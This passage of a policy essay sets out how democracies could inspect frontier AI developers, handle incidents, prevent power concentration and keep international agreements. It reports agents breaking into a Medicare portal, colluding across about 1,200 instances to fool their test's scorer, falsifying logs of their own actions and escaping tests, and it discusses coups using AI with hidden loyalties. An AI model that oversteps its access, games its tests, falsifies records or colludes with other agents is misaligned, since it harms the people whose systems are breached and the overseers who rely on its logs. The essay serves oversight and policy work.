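| What a model can do before release | The assembly has to judge the danger | The developer and any outside testers it invites | Nobody |
| How the developer uses the model internally | A model can do harm before its release | The developer | Staff, and outsiders whom the model attacks |
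| Incidents | They show whether safeguards work outside tests | The developer and the victim, in their logs | Security researchers |
| Security | A thief could spread a model that the assembly refused to release | The developer and its cloud provider | Intelligence agencies |
| Large training runs | They give early warning of the next model | The developer and the owner of the data centre | Chip suppliers and power companies |

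Training runs are the easiest of these to notice from outside. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many. The data centre's owner and power supplier would see that something large was running, but not what the resulting model could do. Internal use is much harder to observe, because a developer can run a finished model on its own computers for months without telling anyone.

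### Seven ways of finding out

| Method | Access | Independence | Legal force | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Whatever the company chooses to include | None | Some, where a law requires reports and punishes false ones | Low |
| Mandatory incident reports | The facts of one event, afterwards | Little, because the company writes them | Strong, if the law's definition covers the event | Low |
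| Outside audits | Documents and staff, within limits | Weaker if the company picks and pays the auditor | Illinois will require them from 2028 | Medium |
| Evaluators inside companies | Potentially models, logs and staff every day | May fade as evaluators get to know the staff | Usually only a contract | High |
| Government testing institutes | Models that developers submit | High towards companies, lower towards ministers | Britain's relies on consent, while the EU can compel access | High |
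| Protected whistleblowers | What one employee has seen | High | The law protects them but cannot make them speak | Low for the public, high for the employee |
| Open legislative hearings | Witnesses' answers | High towards companies, though parties have their own aims | Many parliaments can summon witnesses | Low |

A company report can be accurate and still leave out how testers got past a model's refusals. An auditor who read the full results would find the omission, but one who comes once a year may miss several versions of a model. Evaluators based at the company could follow each version. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full time at nuclear power plants, and normally moves them within seven years so they don't grow too close to the staff.

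Whistleblowers are most useful alongside inspectors. An employee can say which test results the company has hidden, and an inspector with legal powers can then demand them.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *EU-Kommission* (2026), from the German trade site etailment, reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

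The AI Office first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. The Office sent one set to developers of advanced models, covering safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission did not name the recipients or their countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

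In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has sent only requests for information and is assessing the replies.

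A legal dispute may decide how much the EU can learn about unreleased models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. Even if courts accept this, the Commission's authority over such a model would begin only after the escape.

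In the United States, the main laws are those of three states.

| Law | In force | What it requires | Who checks the developer's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety rules, transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days | No auditor required |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | No auditor required |
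| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, but safety rules and audits from January 2028 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | An outside auditor, every year |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by January 2029 | AI auditors must register and meet standards of independence | It regulates auditors but does not make developers hire one |

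The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers operate across the country. Illinois' main addition is the audit, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A third firm, Cooley, describes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) a broader move from companies' own reports to independent verification.

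SB 315 gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. It forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. But the auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules, so a developer with weak rules can pass. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit, although a smaller company could also train a dangerous model.

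Illinois also lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model. The release assembly would need those facts at least two weeks earlier. Illinois's penalties are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, or $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year.

California's legislators weakened AB 1405 before passing it. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, according to the legislature's summaries on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The enacted version, as summarized there, bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

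The original 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits. Certifiers would compete for developers' business, so the least demanding one might win most of it unless the state withdrew its licence.

### Eighty-three days of silence in Australia

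During an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor.

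The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released through parliament. The table uses Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, though it was still 18 June in California.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
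| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials know by about this date | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It attributed the delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to send the email by 15 August at the latest, at least 26 days earlier than it did.

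Shortening the first 54 days would have required a duty on OpenAI to search its agents' logs regularly, not just a reporting deadline. With a weekly search and a 72-hour reporting deadline, Australia could have known about the breach within ten days if the search had caught it. Catching it would have been hard, since OpenAI found the breach only in a review of billions of training and test runs. But most of a weekly search would be automatic, and it would cover only that week's runs.

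The 72-hour reporting rule in Illinois would not have helped. The law was not yet in force, and it covers only "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but no published evidence suggests that the Medicare agent did this. Any report would also have gone to officials in Illinois rather than to the owner of the computers. A useful reporting duty would cover any unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whatever the damage, and require the developer to tell the owner directly.

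The Australian government had its own failings. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why its systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI emailed its report to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Every country that expects such reports should have a named contact who answers day and night, which would cost very little.

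### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders much better access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe what they learned in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program for their test worked so that they could fool it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions. These falsifications were small and obvious experiments, but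 they matter to any inspector who plans to rely on logs.

The value of the investigation depended on how much OpenAI handed over. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on their third visit OpenAI gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other inspectors could use this test, but it works only if the company has supplied all the messages.

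The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, whether its repairs were adequate, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, all of which a regulator would care about. OpenAI set the investigation period to start on 26 June, eight days after the Medicare breach.

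The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents analyse most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but could not rule out that the model had misled them about its own conduct. A public inspector should use a model from a different developer for this work, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

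OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the investigation. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour makes those more credible, but inspectors who need a company's goodwill to return have a reason to soften bad news.

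The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to have more access than it got, so that they can run the models involved and analyse their training data. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The Board, a US agency that investigates plane crashes, can compel companies to provide evidence and is funded by Congress, so it doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. A similar agency for AI would be the best way to investigate serious incidents.

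### Staff, pay and computing power

Legal access is of little use to an agency that cannot analyse what it receives. In six days, the investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. A public team working at the same rate for 250 days a year would need almost $17 million of computing, not counting salaries. OpenAI also raised the limit on the investigators' use of its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. It could have slowed the investigation by refusing to do so, without withholding any documents.

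Governments can reduce this dependence by running tests on their own computers. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' claims. The model still has to come from the developer, which could submit a safer version than the one it plans to sell. Inspectors can guard against this by computing a hash of the submitted model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the released model's code is different, it isn't the version they tested. The release assembly could use the same check to enforce its rule that an approval covers only the version the testers examined.

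Staff are harder to get than computers, because frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times what most civil servants earn. Some American financial regulators have their own pay scales so that they can compete with private employers, and an AI inspectorate should too. Borrowing staff from developers would be cheaper, but those staff would be inspecting their past and future employers.

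Developers can pay for this oversight without gaining control over it. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its AI law. Because the law imposes the charge, a developer cannot withhold the money from an agency that criticises it, as it could withhold free computing power.

### Secrets, leaks and paid auditors

Developers reasonably fear that inspectors will reveal trade secrets, since a competitor would pay a great deal to know how a rival trains its models. SB 315 lets developers keep the documents on their premises and stop auditors from copying them. Developers can also black out parts of what they publish, but must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as secrecy allows. OpenAI showed METR's team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so inspection and secrecy are compatible. But a developer may call an embarrassing fact a trade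 secret, and a judge or regulator should decide such disputes.

Security is a stronger objection. Attackers can use test results to get past a model's refusals, and every copy of a model is another target for thieves. Governments cannot always keep this material secure. The Medicare agent, for example, broke into an outdated government system. Inspectors should therefore do most of their work on the developer's computers. A few dozen inspectors would add little risk at a company where far more employees already have access.

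There is good evidence that auditors will please whoever pays them, and that changing how they are chosen, paid and checked reduces the problem. In a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues compared the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, with a reformed one. Under the reforms, auditors were randomly assigned to plants, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and faced repeat checks of their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. AI audits require more judgement than measuring smoke, so a second auditor could find it harder to prove the first one wrong. But Illinois could easily assign auditors itself and pay them from the fees it already plans to collect.

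Reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through its own review, but a developer that expects a heavy fine for every problem it reports may choose not to do such reviews. The law should require these reviews and reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that skip them or hide what they find.

### Informing officials and informing the public

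Much of this information may reach officials but not the public. Under SB 315, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from Illinois' freedom of information law. The public will get combined, anonymous figures once a year, starting in 2029.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators held general discussions of AI with technology executives and other guests. The meetings were closed to the public and press. Hickok and Rotenberg asked Schumer at the time to open them, and point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that the Senate never released a comprehensive record.

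Senators may have learned a lot in these forums, but voters could not tell whether an executive had misled the senators, or whether a senator who heard of a danger had done anything about it. Experts outside the room could not correct false claims. The release assembly would have the same problem if its members heard all the evidence in private.

Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the closed forums contributed to the failure of several AI bills. This is harder to accept because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Congress also held open hearings that year, including one where Hickok testified, without passing the laws she wanted. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates countries partly on public participation. They make a stronger case that openness supports accountability than that it helps pass bills.

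Public questioning by Australia's parliament has drawn information from both OpenAI and the government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee for the Medicare breach and described the company's new controls, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In November, a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of messages about the incident, which gave more detail about OpenAI's delay and showed that the government had also delayed.

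Some evidence has to stay secret for a time, such as instructions for an attack that still works. A legislature or assembly can hear it in a closed session and publish the subject, the names of the witnesses and a date for releasing the rest. Officials who want to extend the secrecy should have to give their reasons in public.

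## Keeping AI from concentrating power in a few hands

Inspectors may discover that a developer has ignored the release assembly, but they can't make it obey. A judge has to issue an order, police officers have to enforce it, and the developer's engineers have to shut the model down. Democratic control relies on such people, and advanced AI could make many of them unnecessary.

### The power to refuse

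In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders would not fight them, but civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers across the country went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

Rulers and owners need other people's cooperation even for projects that nobody opposes. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Each group that rulers and owners depend on can refuse to cooperate, and AI that did the group's work would remove that check.

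| Group | What it can withhold | What would remove the check |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Force | Armed drones and surveillance systems that obey one commander |
| Officials | The payments, records and instructions that put an order into effect | AI agents that process orders without objecting |
| Workers | Labour | AI and robots that do the same work more cheaply |
| Taxpayers | Revenue | A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies |

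Suppose an order to strike opposition supporters off the electoral register has to pass through 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so a model with a 10% chance of refusing would let the order through 90% of the time. But using one model can also help, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would stop them all. Whether AI makes such abuses easier or harder therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and who can change it.

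### Sudden seizure by a few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize a government if AI systems replaced the people whose help a coup now requires. They worry about systems that openly obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and this route to one requires governments to give AI systems control of force before checking whom the systems obey. Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, but in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that an army used to moving slowly may have no habit of careful vetting when competition with a rival suddenly makes it hurry. If one developer is far ahead, its own models may also be the only ones able to check the systems it sells.

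These replies show that a seizure is possible, but not that it is likely. The plotters would also need AI that reliably obeyed them. In 2026 even OpenAI could not keep its agents inside their tests, so anyone planning a coup with similar agents would have taken a large risk. Better methods of controlling AI would reduce that risk for everyone, including plotters.

### An economic lead that becomes political power

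Hadshar gives more weight to wealth than Davidson does. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people with the right skills, persuade them and organise them. But AI workers can be copied as fast as their owner can buy computing power. A company with better AI could earn more, run more AI workers and use them to improve its AI further. It could then spend its wealth on political influence, or become so rich that governments could not enforce decisions against it.

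In the extreme version, one country or company "outgrows the world". If its economy grows at a yearly rate g while the rest of the world grows at r, then after t years

output relative to the rest = starting ratio × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^t

No country now has more than a quarter of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. A country that started with a quarter and grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would need more than 24 years to reach 99% of world output. Even if it doubled its output every year, it would need almost nine years. If the other countries matched its growth rate after three years of 30% growth, it would have about 40%.

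The lead therefore has to last even as competitors copy the technology and other countries control some of the chips, minerals and customers. Hadshar calls this scenario speculative. But a company could dominate one government with less than 99% of the world's output, especially if that government relies on the company for tax revenue and for the AI that runs its ministries.

### Loss of influence without a plot

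*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. People steer the economy and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. They also do so without trying, because companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

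Suppose a delivery company lets AI choose its routes, suppliers and staff, and undercuts a competitor whose managers check each decision. The competitor has to hand over its decisions too, or close. As more companies do the same, fewer people earn wages, so companies have less reason to make what people want. The companies lobby for rules that favour automation, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to agree. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay prosperous for a while as they lost influence. In a worse scenario, people could no longer afford land and energy that AI systems also used.

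In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare a government that relies on taxes from AI companies to one that relies on oil. A state that taxes wages earns more if its people are educated and healthy, whereas a state that sells oil can neglect them. Oil provides about 30% of public revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift in public revenue towards taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. A rise in that figure would be an imperfect sign of such a shift, since many companies that pay these taxes also employ a lot of people.

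Norway is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic. Hadshar suggests this may be because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because oil has never provided most of its revenue. Only the first explanation would be reassuring for today's democracies. Timor-Leste offers some hope, because it has drawn most of its public revenue from oil and gas for much of its short history and still holds competitive elections, although it still needs human soldiers and officials.

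Autocrats sometimes share oil money with their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources. But between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell by 94% in Oman (from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births) and by only 59% in Equatorial Guinea (from 263 to 109). Eibl and Hertog, political scientists quoted by Drago and Laine, think rulers are more generous when they are more afraid of losing power. If so, automated police would make generosity less likely, because rulers would have less to fear from a revolt.

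The argument for gradual disempowerment is weakest in its assumptions about resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the opposition that could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it. There has been plenty of resistance so far. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026. Even so, Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

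Hadshar's interviewer also raises the good objection that pensioners and unemployed people keep the vote although they do little or no paid work. This shows that political rights need not depend on economic usefulness. But these people live in states that still need most other adults, and nobody knows whether the same rights would survive if the state needed almost no one.

### Signs of concentration in 2026

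Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Very few companies or governments could match that, which makes it hard for new competitors to enter. But the four compete with one another, rent much of their computing power to others, and may lose money on the investment.

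Computing power depends heavily on one supplier. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which designs AI chips, earned $89 billion from data centres in one quarter. Nvidia's size gives it power over the rival developers it sells to, but doesn't give any of them power over the others. The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor, but the owner's share of all AI computing can't be worked out from the size of one site. A regulator would need to know that share and who could cut off the owner's computing power.

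The gap between closed and open models roughly measures how far the public is behind the leading companies. In late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best open-weight model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Anyone with enough computers could therefore run a strong model, though not the strongest. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any lead a developer has kept internal, which matters most for a seizure of power.

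### Political spending by AI companies and their owners

Two networks of super PACs spent more than $110 million of AI-related money on the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are American groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz | Anthropic |
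| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised. OpenAI is not among the named donors, and both companies stress that they are independent of the groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

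Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would probably have won anyway, so its high success rate is weak evidence of its influence. In the most expensive race, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and he lost his primary. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so it is hard to say that money decided the result. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), says that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in primaries went on this race. That may have warned other legislators how much money could be spent in their own races if they write an AI law.

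Politicians don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, which gives politicians a strong reason to resist the industry's influence. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so it takes fewer senators to block a law than to pass one, and the industry could succeed with modest influence over a few of them.

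Voters also had trouble seeing who was trying to influence them. AI-funded ads usually avoided mentioning AI, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

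These sums were small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the election. Musk controls xAI, a frontier developer, so counting only the AI groups' spending leaves out most of the political money from people who own such companies. The two networks disagreed about regulation, but both promote AI, so voters who wanted much less of it had no comparable group to support.

### Countermeasures

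No single measure blocks all three routes, but several cover more than one.

| Measure | Who would enact it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No secret or unrestricted internal use of strong models | The legislature, or a developer by contract | Slower research, and some risk that disclosures help thieves |
| Published rules on whom a model obeys | Developers, under a law that requires publication and tests | Little to publish, much more to verify |
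| Government AI that puts the law above any one official | The legislature, through rules on purchasing and use | Delays when the law is unclear |
| Several holders of strong models | The legislature and friendly governments | Duplicate computers and more targets for thieves |
| Shared income or ownership | The legislature, through taxes or a public fund | Lower profits, and perhaps less investment |
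| Protected elections and courts | The legislature, sometimes with a constitutional amendment | Public money and less privacy for donors |

Rules on internal use matter even when the public process works. If the release assembly refuses to approve the model, only the developer can use it, so a decision meant to protect hospitals also increases the developer's advantage. A refusal should therefore limit internal use to listed purposes, such as safety testing and software repair. The developer should log every use, and no executive acting alone should be able to switch off the logs.

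Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave. If a developer published its document, outsiders could test whether the model follows the rules in it, such as a ban on helping an executive deceive the company's board. Publication doesn't prove that the developer trained the model to follow the document. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to another model it helps build, so auditors would need access to the training process as well as the finished model.

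Governments need a similar rule for the AI they use. Suppose a minister tells a system to remove 50,000 people from the electoral register a week before a vote. The system could do this within minutes, but under such a rule it would follow the law, refuse the order, record it and alert the electoral commission. Even if the minister had evidence that some entries were false, the system should not change the register until a court had ruled. The rule restrains officials who break the law, but it would not stop a majority from changing the law. The law should also require human staff to make arrests, use armed force and count votes, because they can refuse an order that a model has been trained to accept.

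When the strongest AI is too dangerous to share widely, 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Parliament's researchers and the courts would then have the same tools as the ministries they check. Otherwise, a ministry could use AI to draft a thousand-page bill and give legislators without AI a week to work out what it changes. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that one government could not switch off everyone else's AI.

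Sharing the income from AI would protect people from poverty, but it would not restore the bargaining power they had as workers. Hadshar points out that workers can withhold their labour, whereas people who live on handouts depend on the state's goodwill. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could still vote, and the next governor won after promising full payments. Shares in AI companies would be harder for a government to take back than a yearly payment, but the law would have to restrict their sale. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply.

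Shared income depends on sound elections, so the rules on political money matter too. The US Supreme Court treats limits on independent political spending as limits on speech, so a cap would probably need a constitutional amendment. Congress could more easily require groups to name the people behind their money before election day.

### Asking the powerful to limit themselves

The people who would have to adopt these measures would often lose power under them. A governing party may like AI that obeys ministers, and a developer's executives may like having the best model to themselves. 80,000 Hours is hopeful because even most powerful people could lose out to a competitor, which gives them a reason to support limits. But a leader who expects to win has a reason to oppose them, and everyone would rather limit the others first. For example, a developer may support rules for the army while opposing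 rules for its own research.

Delaying when a rule takes effect can weaken this conflict of interest. Under the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election, so members can't be sure of receiving a raise they vote for. Limits on government AI could also begin after the next election. The party in power would then have to consider how its opponents might use an unrestricted system.

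A body chosen by lottery avoids part of the conflict of interest because its members have no office to protect. Drago and Laine also want institutions to move closer to ordinary people as AI grows more powerful. But incumbents usually decide whether to hold an assembly and what to do with its proposals. In 2004, 160 residents of British Columbia, chosen by lottery, proposed a new voting system for the Canadian province. It won 57.7% of the vote in a referendum the following year, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. A second referendum in 2009 clearly rejected the proposal. For an assembly on AI and government power, the law would need to set its remit, its date and the rule for adopting its proposals before anyone knew what it would recommend.

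80,000 Hours warns that public discussion of power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize power first because it expects the other to. This is a good reason to keep detailed plans of attack out of public debate, but not to avoid the subject, because legislators can discuss audits and human control of arrests without describing how to stage a coup.

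### More holders, more risk

Giving strong models to more organisations creates more checks on power but also more chances for misuse. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5% with five independent holders and about 40% with 50. For a model that could be used to attack hospitals, a handful of holders is therefore safer than one or many.

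Courts, auditors and legislators could also share a model that runs on one set of well-guarded computers, instead of holding separate copies. But whoever ran those computers could read their questions, change the answers or cut them off before an important vote. Using two operators under different control would cost more but make such abuse much harder.

A strong regulator has a similar drawback. Officials who can inspect every developer and halt any model make it harder for executives to seize power, but could more easily seize it themselves. A single international project would remove the race that tempts developers to neglect safety, but an ambitious person would then need to capture only one organisation. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented scenario in which a government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council, and the leading company obtains three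 of the seats. The company also supplies AI advisers that gradually steer the council's decisions, and this control over information gives it more influence than its votes do.

Governments can limit this danger by dividing the work. The agency that tests models should not operate them, and neither it nor the operator should choose the judges who hear complaints. Assemblies need a similar separation, because a sponsor can shape the question they consider and the evidence they see. The regulator, the courts and the assembly should each use a different supplier for the AI that advises them, since a single supplier could influence all three at once.

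### Will competition or existing institutions be enough?

Some people expect power to stay distributed without special measures. AI may turn out less capable than its developers hope, or progress may slow enough for rivals to catch up. Several companies already sell strong models, and customers can switch between them. If cheap AI gives everyone good advice, it may reduce the advantage of people who can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

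Competition protects well against one dominant company but much less against gradual disempowerment, because it pushes companies to replace people with AI. A clerk has no more bargaining power when ten developers offer AI that can do the clerk's work than when one does.

The case for existing institutions is stronger. Voters, journalists, courts and opposition parties all have power to lose, and the 2026 elections showed that hostile voters can counter a lot of campaign money. Hadshar concedes that if AI had stopped improving when she gave her interview, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her fear is about AI that can do most human work.

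Nobody knows when or whether AI will replace police officers and election staff, but waiting for proof would make some protections harder to win. A law that keeps people in charge of arrests and vote counts has natural supporters while those workers still have their jobs, and will have far fewer once they have been replaced.

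## Reaching and keeping agreements across countries

A country's limits on AI apply only within its borders. If the release assembly rejects the model and the competitor three months behind is abroad, hospitals may gain only three months to repair their systems. The developer's government may also ask why its own company should wait. Restraint would last only if the two governments agreed to it and each believed the other was keeping its word.

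### When it pays to slow down

Suppose two states each choose either to race to develop AI or to pace its development, which means slowing it until safeguards catch up. The numbers are the values each state places on the outcome.

| | State B paces | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A paces** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| **State A races** | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

Both states prefer pacing together to racing together. But A does better by racing, whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B has the same incentive, so both race and each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

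Inspections can change the result. Suppose the two states agree to pace, but A secretly races. With probability p, B finds out and races too, which reduces A's result to 1. On average, A gets

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 to a government, and cheating is worth 4 − 3p on average, where p is the chance of being caught. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when p is above 1/3. If a government caught cheating also loses 1 at home, for instance because voters punish it, cheating is worth 4 − 4p, and p only needs to be above 1/4.

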